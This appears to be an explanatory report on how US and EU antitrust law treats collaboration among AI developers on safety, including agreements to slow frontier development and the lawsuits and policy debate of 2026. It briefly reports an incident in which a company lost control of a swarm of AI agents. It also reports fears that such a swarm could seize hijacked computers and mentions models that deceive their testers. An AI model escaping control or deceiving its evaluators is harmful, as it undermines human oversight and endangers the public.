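The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce". It applies only to agreements between separate companies. A developer that pauses on its own, as OpenAI did in 2026, does not break Section 1, even if customers have to wait for a product. Competitors that each decide independently to pause do not break it either. Nicholas Felstead notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts do not treat similar behaviour by rivals as proof of an agreement. But an agreement need not be in writing, and a court has reason to infer one when companies discuss their release dates and then all delay.

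Read literally, Section 1 would ban almost every contract, because contracts restrain the people who sign them. Courts therefore apply it only to unreasonable restraints, using two main tests. Under the per se rule, courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without examining their effects. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall under this rule. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then point to its benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

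The Department of Justice, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases, though only the Department of Justice can bring criminal ones. Private plaintiffs file most of the suits and can recover three times their losses. If one agency promises not to sue, the others and private plaintiffs still can.

### Why safety is a weak defence

The U.S. Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to excuse an agreement on the ground that competition was doing harm. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), large oil companies had arranged to buy surplus gasoline that small refiners were selling cheaply, and said that these sales were ruining the industry. The Court ruled that a combination with the purpose and effect of "raising, depressing, fixing, pegging, or stabilizing the price" is illegal per se, whatever problem it was meant to solve. It added that tacit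 approval from federal officials could not have made the scheme legal. Informal encouragement from the White House would therefore not protect an agreement between AI companies to pace development.

The closest precedent for AI safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics forbade engineers to quote a price until a client had selected them. The client could then negotiate the price, and go to another engineer if they couldn't agree. The Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work that endangered the public. The argument that competition makes AI less safe has much the same structure.

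The Court ruled against the Society without deciding whether its prediction was right. It accepted that competition may lead some suppliers to sell defective products, but called the safety defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court said that Congress had chosen competition and only Congress could make exceptions. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also hurt people, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

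Part of the Court's reasoning applies poorly to AI. The Court presumed that competition improves every element of a bargain, including safety, because buyers can choose among alternatives. A bystander harmed in a cyberattack isn't party to the bargain and has no such choice. But the Court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad in a particular market, even though it expected the presumption to fail sometimes.

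The opinion leaves room for some safety measures. Engineers could decide on their own not to quote a price, and clients could choose to ignore price. A footnote adds that courts have upheld marketing restrictions related to product safety that had no anticompetitive effect and served mainly to protect the public or to protect the seller from liability.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about 100 lawyers in Washington who regularly defended poor people accused of crimes were paid at most $30 an hour, and they refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The city gave in within two weeks. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low and that defendants got better lawyers because of the boycott. It still held that the lawyers had broken the law, "no matter how altruistic the motives".

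The same opinion protects joint lobbying, so AI companies may campaign together for a law that slows all of them down. But they may not agree to slow down in order to put pressure on Congress, because the restriction would come from their own agreement and would affect customers even if Congress did nothing.

### How a court might treat a pacing agreement

The line describing output restrictions as "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act prohibits comes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents of the University of Oklahoma* (1984), though Holland & Knight attributes it to *Professional Engineers*. The case concerned a plan that limited how many college football games could appear on television. The source matters because the U.S. Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule in that case, even though the plan restricted output. It applied the rule of reason, since teams have to agree on some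 things for a sports league to exist, but still struck the plan down. The Court used the rule of reason again in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), on limits to what colleges could give their athletes, and the NCAA lost that case too.

Courts sometimes avoid the per se rule when they have no experience with a type of agreement, and developers could argue that this applies to pacing agreements. The comparison with sport is a weaker argument, because football teams need common rules to play, whereas AI companies have released models for years without agreeing on dates. A court could easily conclude that a bare promise to delay is an ordinary output restriction.

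An agreement that avoids the per se rule might still be unlawful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-month delay costs customers $200 million and prevents an expected $1 billion of harm to people who have no dealings with the companies. Society gains $800 million. A court that followed *Professional Engineers* would count the $200 million against the agreement and ignore the $1 billion, because protecting bystanders is not a benefit to competition. The companies would do better to argue that the agreement helps customers, for example by giving them test results they can compare.

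### Joint safety work, from low risk to high

The more decisions an agreement takes away from individual companies, the riskier it is. The table ranks the main kinds of joint work by their risk under American law.

| Joint activity | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities | Low | Companies learn about threats, not about one another's business plans |
| Joint safety research | Low | It produces knowledge, and each company still decides what to sell |
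| Common tests | Low to moderate | Customers can compare products, but a test can also exclude a competitor |
| Shared release thresholds | Moderate to high | A company gives up part of its freedom to decide when a model is ready |
| Agreed limits on training or release dates | High | They restrict output directly |

A developer that discovers a way around its own safeguards can warn others without mentioning prices, customers or launch plans. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information. Warnings about an unreleased model carry more legal risk, because competitors might work out what the model can do and when it will come out. Sending such warnings only to security staff would reduce that risk.

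Companies doing joint research might pool computing power or build a model used only for safety experiments. A court would normally judge such a project under the rule of reason. The partners would face greater legal risk if they also promised not to do their own research, or used their meetings to discuss products.

Common tests have a similar advantage, and developers have tried a limited version. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead sees testing only public models as a possible shortcoming, since testing unreleased ones could find problems earlier. Testing unreleased models would also reveal more about a competitor's plans.

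Companies can use even a genuine safety standard to shut out competitors. Makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires, once packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust law. Large AI developers could do something similar by choosing a safety test that open-weight models are bound to fail.

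A common test becomes riskier once companies promise to act on the results. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Its competitors then pause work on similar models until safeguards are in place. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange this:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
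- If the companies sign a contract to pause, a court may treat it as an output restriction.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, one company's failed test still stops the others' work. An independent auditor and objective criteria would at least help the companies argue for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, the companies do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

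Agreements between companies to limit computing power or release dates are the hardest to defend, even when their purpose is modest. A federal executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Several companies might be willing to give it 90 days if their competitors did the same. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law would probably stop them from agreeing to this. It would be at least as hard to defend an agreement to set a minimum price to fund safety research, or to divide the market so that one company served businesses and another served consumers.

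In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The company could stop competing without an agreement, but it would need the project's consent to assist it. OpenAI expects to make "case-by-case agreements", which could be subject to Section 1.

### What each form of legal protection covers

Companies can get several kinds of legal assurance before they start working together. Most of it comes from government agencies, which can say how they intend to enforce the law but cannot stop customers from suing. In September 2026, for example, chatbot subscribers brought *Buist v. Anthropic* over AI leaders' support for a slowdown.

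| Form of protection | What it offers | Are private lawsuits still possible? | Does it cover agreed delays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's view of a specific plan | Yes | Only if the department accepts them |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | The agencies' general view of sharing threat information | Yes | No |
| 2015 cybersecurity law | An exemption for sharing threat information | Not for exempt sharing | No |
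| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and lower damages after notification | Yes | No |
| 2000 collaboration guidelines, now withdrawn | "Safety zones" free from most agency challenges | Yes | No |
| Supervised agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence in court | Yes, but companies have a defence | Possibly |
| Bill of July 2026 | An exemption for sharing information and for agreed delays | Yes, but companies have a defence | Yes, after notice |

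A business review letter suits a detailed plan, such as one for a joint laboratory with a list of members and rules on confidential information. The FTC's advisory opinions serve a similar purpose. Both procedures often take months, which is too slow for a newly discovered flaw but perhaps acceptable for a testing programme that will run for years. Neither a letter nor an opinion binds private plaintiffs, although courts may find the agencies' views persuasive, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq.

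In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement covers sharing technical details, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it. It is a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, but it does not address the pace of development or the timing of releases.

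Congress went further the next year with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The act exempts companies from antitrust law when they share threat information for cybersecurity purposes, so it also protects them from private claims. But it was written for ordinary computer security and may not cover a warning that a model deceives its testers. The law is also temporary, and ArcaMax reported that a long-term renewal was still held up in June 2026, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

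The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and broadened in 1993, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and to organisations that develop standards, under both federal and state antitrust law. Partners that notify the government can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, which would reduce the $300 million in the earlier example to $100 million. They may also recover their legal fees if they win.

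However, the Act protects research partners only when they make or carry out a contract, so it may not cover informal calls between safety teams. It also doesn't protect agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of a partner's products, which leaves out most pacing agreements. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers.

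The US antitrust agencies' 2000 guidelines for collaboration between competitors had safety zones, in which the agencies would normally not challenge an agreement. One covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. Another covered research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. With six comparable developers, at most three could have worked together within this second zone, so a safety test that every developer uses would have fallen outside it. The zones also excluded agreements that were illegal per se.

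The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and in February 2026 they opened a public inquiry on replacing them. They were still working on new ones in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts. Several of the experts wanted the safety zones back because clear limits make it easier to advise clients. The old limits would not have helped frontier developers much, so restoring them unchanged would do little for AI safety.

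Government supervision can protect companies from antitrust liability if a statute provides for it. The Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust claims if they follow an approved plan. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The government used this procedure for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It might extend to some AI risks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, but nobody has tested whether it covers a general slowdown in AI development.

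### The proposed exemption for AI security

A new statute would be a narrower option. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute, an American policy group, drafted an exemption for companies that share information about the risks of frontier models. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced on 23 July, would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI.

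The bill covers six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of control over an AI system, and theft of models by countries such as China. Companies that agree on a delay would first have to tell the Department of Justice in writing which risk they meant to reduce and what they would restrict, but they would not need its approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. Only an insubstantial part of their conduct could serve any other purpose.

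That condition could be hard to meet, because an agreement that ends a race can also raise the companies' profits. Higher profits do not prove a selfish purpose, but a plaintiff would look for emails in which executives welcomed the extra profit. The companies that gain most from ending a race may therefore have the most difficulty proving that their motives were not selfish, even if the delay also makes the public safer.

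The bill also limits the government's power to stop a harmful agreement. The attorney general could stop a delay only if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example by helping a less careful foreign developer take the lead. A large cost to customers would not be enough. The notices would be confidential, so customers might not know an agreement existed. Publishing a summary after the danger had passed would let outsiders check whether companies were abusing the exemption.

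Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another, citing *Professional Engineers*, thought that agencies should not weigh safety against competition, and preferred guidance partly because the agencies could withdraw it if it became outdated. But if *Professional Engineers* rules out such weighing, only Congress, not agency guidance, can make an agreed delay lawful.

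### European law gives safety more weight

Article 101(1) of the EU's main treaty on how the Union works bans agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that limit production, technical development or investment, a fair description of a pacing agreement. Unlike American law, the treaty also has a general exception. Article 101(3) permits a restrictive agreement if the companies can prove that:

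1. it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
2. consumers get a fair share of the benefit
3. each restriction is necessary to achieve the benefit
4. it does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

An agreement to stop selling a product can meet these conditions. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers with nearly all of the European market to agree to stop making and importing their least efficient models. Customers had less choice and some paid more, but they saved on electricity, and the Commission also counted the reduction in pollution as a benefit. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

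Under the sustainability chapter of the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, benefits to society count only if the people who receive them overlap substantially with the product's consumers. Those consumers must also gain enough to make up for their losses. An agreement that prevented a global catastrophe would protect almost all of a developer's European customers. One that prevented attacks on a few hospitals would mostly help people who aren't the developer's customers, so it might fail the test even if its total benefit exceeded its cost.

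The chapter also has a safe harbour for sustainability standards. To qualify, companies must develop the standard openly, let others join or stay out, and share no more sensitive information than they need to. Each company must remain free to exceed the standard. Either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the companies' combined market share must not exceed 20%. The chapter's examples of sustainability include fighting climate change and protecting human rights. AI safety is not among them, though the list is open-ended. A minimum safety test might meet these conditions, but common release dates would leave companies little freedom to differ.

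Companies can also agree to be less careful. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The businesses in Tsoy's model would make the same kind of agreement if they could. An AI safety agreement should therefore set a minimum amount of testing and always leave companies free to do more.

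In a 2021 article, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how EU competition law applies to cooperation between AI developers. They considered proposals ranging from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, to responsible publication of research. They found possible conflicts with the law but argued that careful design could reduce them. Such conflicts are easier to reduce for joint research than for an agreement to slow AI development. The EU already exempts many joint research agreements, on the grounds that partners with complementary skills can develop products that are better or arrive sooner.

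European law is more open to a safety argument than American law, but it gives companies less certainty in advance. They have to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. If they judge wrongly, customers can sue them in national courts. An American exemption would not protect them in Europe, so developers that sell worldwide would have to satisfy both systems.

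### Does antitrust law deter useful safety work?

AI companies have said for years that antitrust law discourages them from cooperating. The fear can be reasonable even when a lawsuit is unlikely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint project is worth $5 million to a company and has a 1% chance of leading to damages of $500 million, which the court would triple. The expected legal cost is $15 million, so the company drops the project. If official guidance reduced the chance to 0.1%, the expected cost would fall to $1.5 million and the project would go ahead. Much of the project's benefit might go to the public, and the company doesn't count that part.

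The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission reported in 2014 that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. Just Security describes a similar problem in AI, based partly on private remarks by developers' staff. Researchers often need to contact a competitor quickly, but in-house lawyers need time to study the facts. Small companies may lack the staff for such reviews, and they are not members of the Frontier Model Forum.

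The most specific example concerns distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. American developers have accused Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. This is evidence that legal caution prevented a discussion, but it is weaker evidence about safety work that brings companies no commercial gain, because distillation also threatens their profits.

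The Just Security contributors who make this argument also have an interest in it, because they drafted an earlier version of the exemption through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill. They acknowledge that commercial and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company that does not want to help its competitors can blame antitrust law instead of admitting this, just as a company that weakens its safety policy can blame competition.

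Felstead, who supports reform, concedes that most safety cooperation would probably survive the rule of reason. Antitrust officials have doubted that companies need an exemption, and the lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that companies have more room for joint work than the debate suggests. Some of that work already happens, such as the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models. The fear of antitrust liability therefore looks exaggerated for cooperation on vulnerabilities, research and most shared tests, where prompt guidance might remove it. The fear is well founded for agreements on release dates, which the law does obstruct.

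Just Security does not document a joint safety project that companies planned and then abandoned on legal advice. Such a case would be better evidence. A useful record would show what the companies proposed, which part worried their lawyers, and whether they had tried a less restrictive version or asked the Department of Justice for a letter. Companies usually keep legal advice secret, but they could describe such projects to Congress or the department in confidence. Guidance would be the natural remedy if most of the abandoned projects were exchanges of technical information, but if most were agreements to delay, Congress would have to decide whether to allow them.

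## The 2026 dispute over a joint slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to let frontier developers discuss slowing down together. Within a week, the heads of three rival companies had publicly backed him, the chair of the FTC had warned against an antitrust exemption, and four subscribers had sued the companies over an alleged agreement.

### From mandatory tests to a slower pace

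Amodei had first asked for a law. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws such as California's SB 53, which mainly make developers disclose what they do, were no longer enough. He proposed rules modelled on those for aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the system, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only if it judged the risks from these four dangers unacceptable. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

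This plan needed no antitrust exemption, because the companies would only be obeying the law.

By 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had decided that better testing would not be enough and that companies should also improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI had lost control of a swarm of its agents in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

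He did not propose to stop training. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He believed researchers now had plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan had three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, a step Anthropic took on its own. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. According to Holland & Knight, these limits could apply to the computing power used in training, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

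Amodei knew that the second step was legally risky. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover some conversations about safety. The waiver would let rivals discuss a limit on computing power but not necessarily adopt one, and only adopting a limit would slow them down.

Amodei himself preferred regulation to an agreement. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes another passage of the essay, in which he called regulating all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow down, because it would cover those that refuse to cooperate.

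### The rivals' replies

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says the three men endorsed "variations" of the proposal within hours.

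Two days later Altman said that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. The talks appeared to concern safety measures rather than a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

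Lehane and Amodei could both be right about the law, because Lehane was describing joint safety work and Amodei wanted to discuss limits on progress.

Smaller companies objected to being left out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubted that the industry should police itself. He added that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

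A joint slowdown favours whoever is ahead. If two companies improve their models equally fast and one is six months behind, halving both companies' speed means the follower needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's present level. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want a slowdown, although a company that sincerely feared its own technology would have proposed much the same thing.

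### What the antitrust officials said

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had praised competition among AI developers a month earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he called it "pretty ferocious" and cited near-weekly model releases as evidence. Ferguson saw the greater threat to competition in chips, energy and construction, while Amodei thought the danger was how quickly models were improving.

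On 15 September Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He stressed that this was a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Mondaq also quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging".

An agreement to slow down and regulation that keeps newcomers out can do more harm together than either does alone. If established companies agree to slow down in an open market, a newcomer can win their customers with a better model. If regulation keeps newcomers out but the established companies still compete, customers can still choose among them. With both, customers have neither option. But a newcomer that overtakes careful companies would also defeat the slowdown, so an agreement can't work for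 long unless some rule binds newcomers as well. A threshold that exempts small developers until they approach the frontier would reduce the conflict.

The Department of Justice was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who runs its antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one, as Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports. The administration was considering updating its 2014 guidance on cybersecurity to cover threats from AI. The update would help with the kind of cooperation Lehane described, but probably not with an agreed slowdown.

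Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Koenig says it would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is more than the conversations in Amodei's essay.

Two officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said that existing laws deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products and that the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety.

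Kanter is right that a company can test its own models for as long as it likes, but he doesn't address the problem in the racing models, which is what the company loses if a rival doesn't wait. Khan's answer depends on how well existing law makes companies pay for harm, and the law would probably make them pay for only part of the harm a catastrophe did to outsiders. Still, officials from two administrations that disagree about much of antitrust policy gave similar answers, which suggests that the agencies would be slow to accept a pacing agreement under any president.

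### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. They claim the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, so that subscribers get less for their money. They want to represent everyone in the US who has bought an individual paid subscription to these services since 12 September (Arab48, *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير*, 2026).

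The plaintiffs ask for triple damages and an order against joint limits on the speed of development, computing power and release dates. Each company could still slow down on its own for safety reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept that development should slow, but call an agreement among rivals a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility.

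The plaintiffs have neither the secret messages nor the insider's account that most cartel cases depend on. They allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, his rivals' replies as the acceptance, and Lehane's remarks as the confirmation. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait proves they meant to go ahead anyway.

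The plaintiffs will find it hard to show an agreement on this evidence. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required antitrust plaintiffs to state facts that suggest an actual agreement. Musk did not commit to a particular speed, date or amount of computing power by saying "Dario is right". The public requests for permission could also mean that the companies had not agreed on limits because they thought they needed permission first. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence because it describes weeks of private contact, but he said those contacts were about safety. If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs could demand records of the talks, which would matter far more than the public statements.

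The plaintiffs would also have to prove an injury. To use invented numbers, if a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less, each subscriber would lose $1 a month. Triple damages for ten million subscribers would then be $30 million a month, enough to worry a company. But to prove the 5%, an expert would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement. OpenAI's pause on 20 September and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra make that harder, because OpenAI had its own reasons for both. The plaintiffs also sued only six days after the essay, which left little time for an agreed slowdown to affect customers. An injunction would be easier to obtain in this respect, because a threatened loss can be enough.

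The case was at its earliest stage in late September, and no court had ruled on the claims. Even a weak case burdens the companies. Woodward's friendly words could not settle the matter, because the subscribers did not need the Justice Department's consent to sue.

### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued many of the same companies for the opposite reason, seeking a halt to frontier AI development (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

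| | *Buist v. Anthropic* | Public Citizen and others |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI | The same four and Meta |
| Law | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | California's laws against unfair business practices |
| Use of the executives' statements | Evidence of an agreement to slow down | Evidence that the companies know the danger |
| Order sought | No joint limits on development | No further development of the most advanced models |

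A company can face both lawsuits without having to break one law to obey the other. Each defendant could stop on its own, which the *Buist* plaintiffs would accept. A court order for all five companies to stop would bind them at the same time without any agreement among them, much as a safety rule would. But the order would not cover developers outside the case, including Chinese ones.

The non-profits also face difficulties. California's unfair competition law lets courts stop "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, but a private plaintiff generally must have lost money or property to sue. A danger to humanity in general does not meet that condition. If the non-profits won, a judge would have to decide which models count as the most advanced and what a company must prove before it may start again. Legislatures usually give such decisions to a regulator with technical staff.

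### The White House accord

President Trump at first rejected the idea of a slowdown. He called the claim that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "hoax", and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI executives, who made voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

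The accord sets out four layers of control and provides for regular meetings on standards, but it gives no antitrust exemption. The companies therefore could not safely use the meetings to agree on release dates. They could discuss minimum internal controls with much less risk.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The White House announced that deadline on 3 December, along with a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to check against.

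It also matters who chooses and pays the evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that could lose $200 million a year has a reason not to offend its client, as garages and rating agencies had. The magazine also questions the independence of METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies but gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties are a weaker conflict of interest than direct payment by an AI company.

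### Guidance, structured talks or a law

On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the closest thing to a survey of professional opinion on the exemption. It had asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Of the seven anonymous answers it quotes, six reject an exemption, and several of those six would welcome guidance.

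The count is a poor measure of what antitrust experts think. The Chamber chose the panel, and readers can't tell whether a respondent has worked for an AI company. Respondents also had to choose between two overlapping answers, that existing law can recognise "genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation" or that the companies need "an exemption or guidance". An expert who wanted guidance but no exemption could reasonably choose either. Someone who had joint research in mind might reject an exemption more readily than someone thinking of a year's delay. The respondents' reasons are more useful than the count. One opposed an exemption on the grounds that developers had already shown they lack the incentive to be safe, and concluded that the best policy was regulation in advance.

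In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse. They propose a structure for safety talks between the companies to use until Washington provides real leadership. Structured talks could make sense as a temporary measure, but they could not make it legal for rivals to agree on a slower pace, so anyone who thinks a slower pace is necessary still needs Congress to act.

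Congress was considering several proposals. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, wanted a limited antitrust exemption for sharing information about serious threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. According to Asianet Newsable, Bloomberg's source said the bill already included the Banks and Schiff proposal. Other senators, including the Republican leader John Thune, were negotiating a separate bill that would require developers of advanced models to have safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing the models. OpenAI said it was open to that bill.

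In November, Amodei also returned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without restraint, and a general slowing of the frontier. He had earlier hoped companies might agree to the last two among themselves.

He also conceded that a leading company can set an example more effectively than a follower, but that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. On that view, a law that brought other companies up to Anthropic's level would not be enough.

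### The objection from China

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the less careful developers may end up ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Amodei wants the US to slow down while keeping or even widening its lead by controlling chip exports, tightening security and acting against companies that copy American models by distillation.

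The plan depends on how large the US lead is and how much export controls slow Chinese developers. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries improve their models equally fast. If the US halves its speed and China does not, China catches up in 12 months. If export controls also cut China's speed by a quarter, catching up takes 24 months. If they cut it by half, the gap does not close. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that the West would keep its lead despite a slowdown.

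The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* is more sceptical. It applies a model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two rivals decide whether to pause. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and whether they are sure the prize exists. In one case, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it. Greater fear of a catastrophe would stop the follower from doing this, but having fewer chips would not. By this reasoning, Amodei should have written less about chips and more about sharing evidence of danger with Beijing.

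A government could use both export controls, which reduce what a country that is behind in AI can do, and evidence about accidents, which may change what it wants to do. But the controls may also make that country trust the evidence less. Chinese state media read the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

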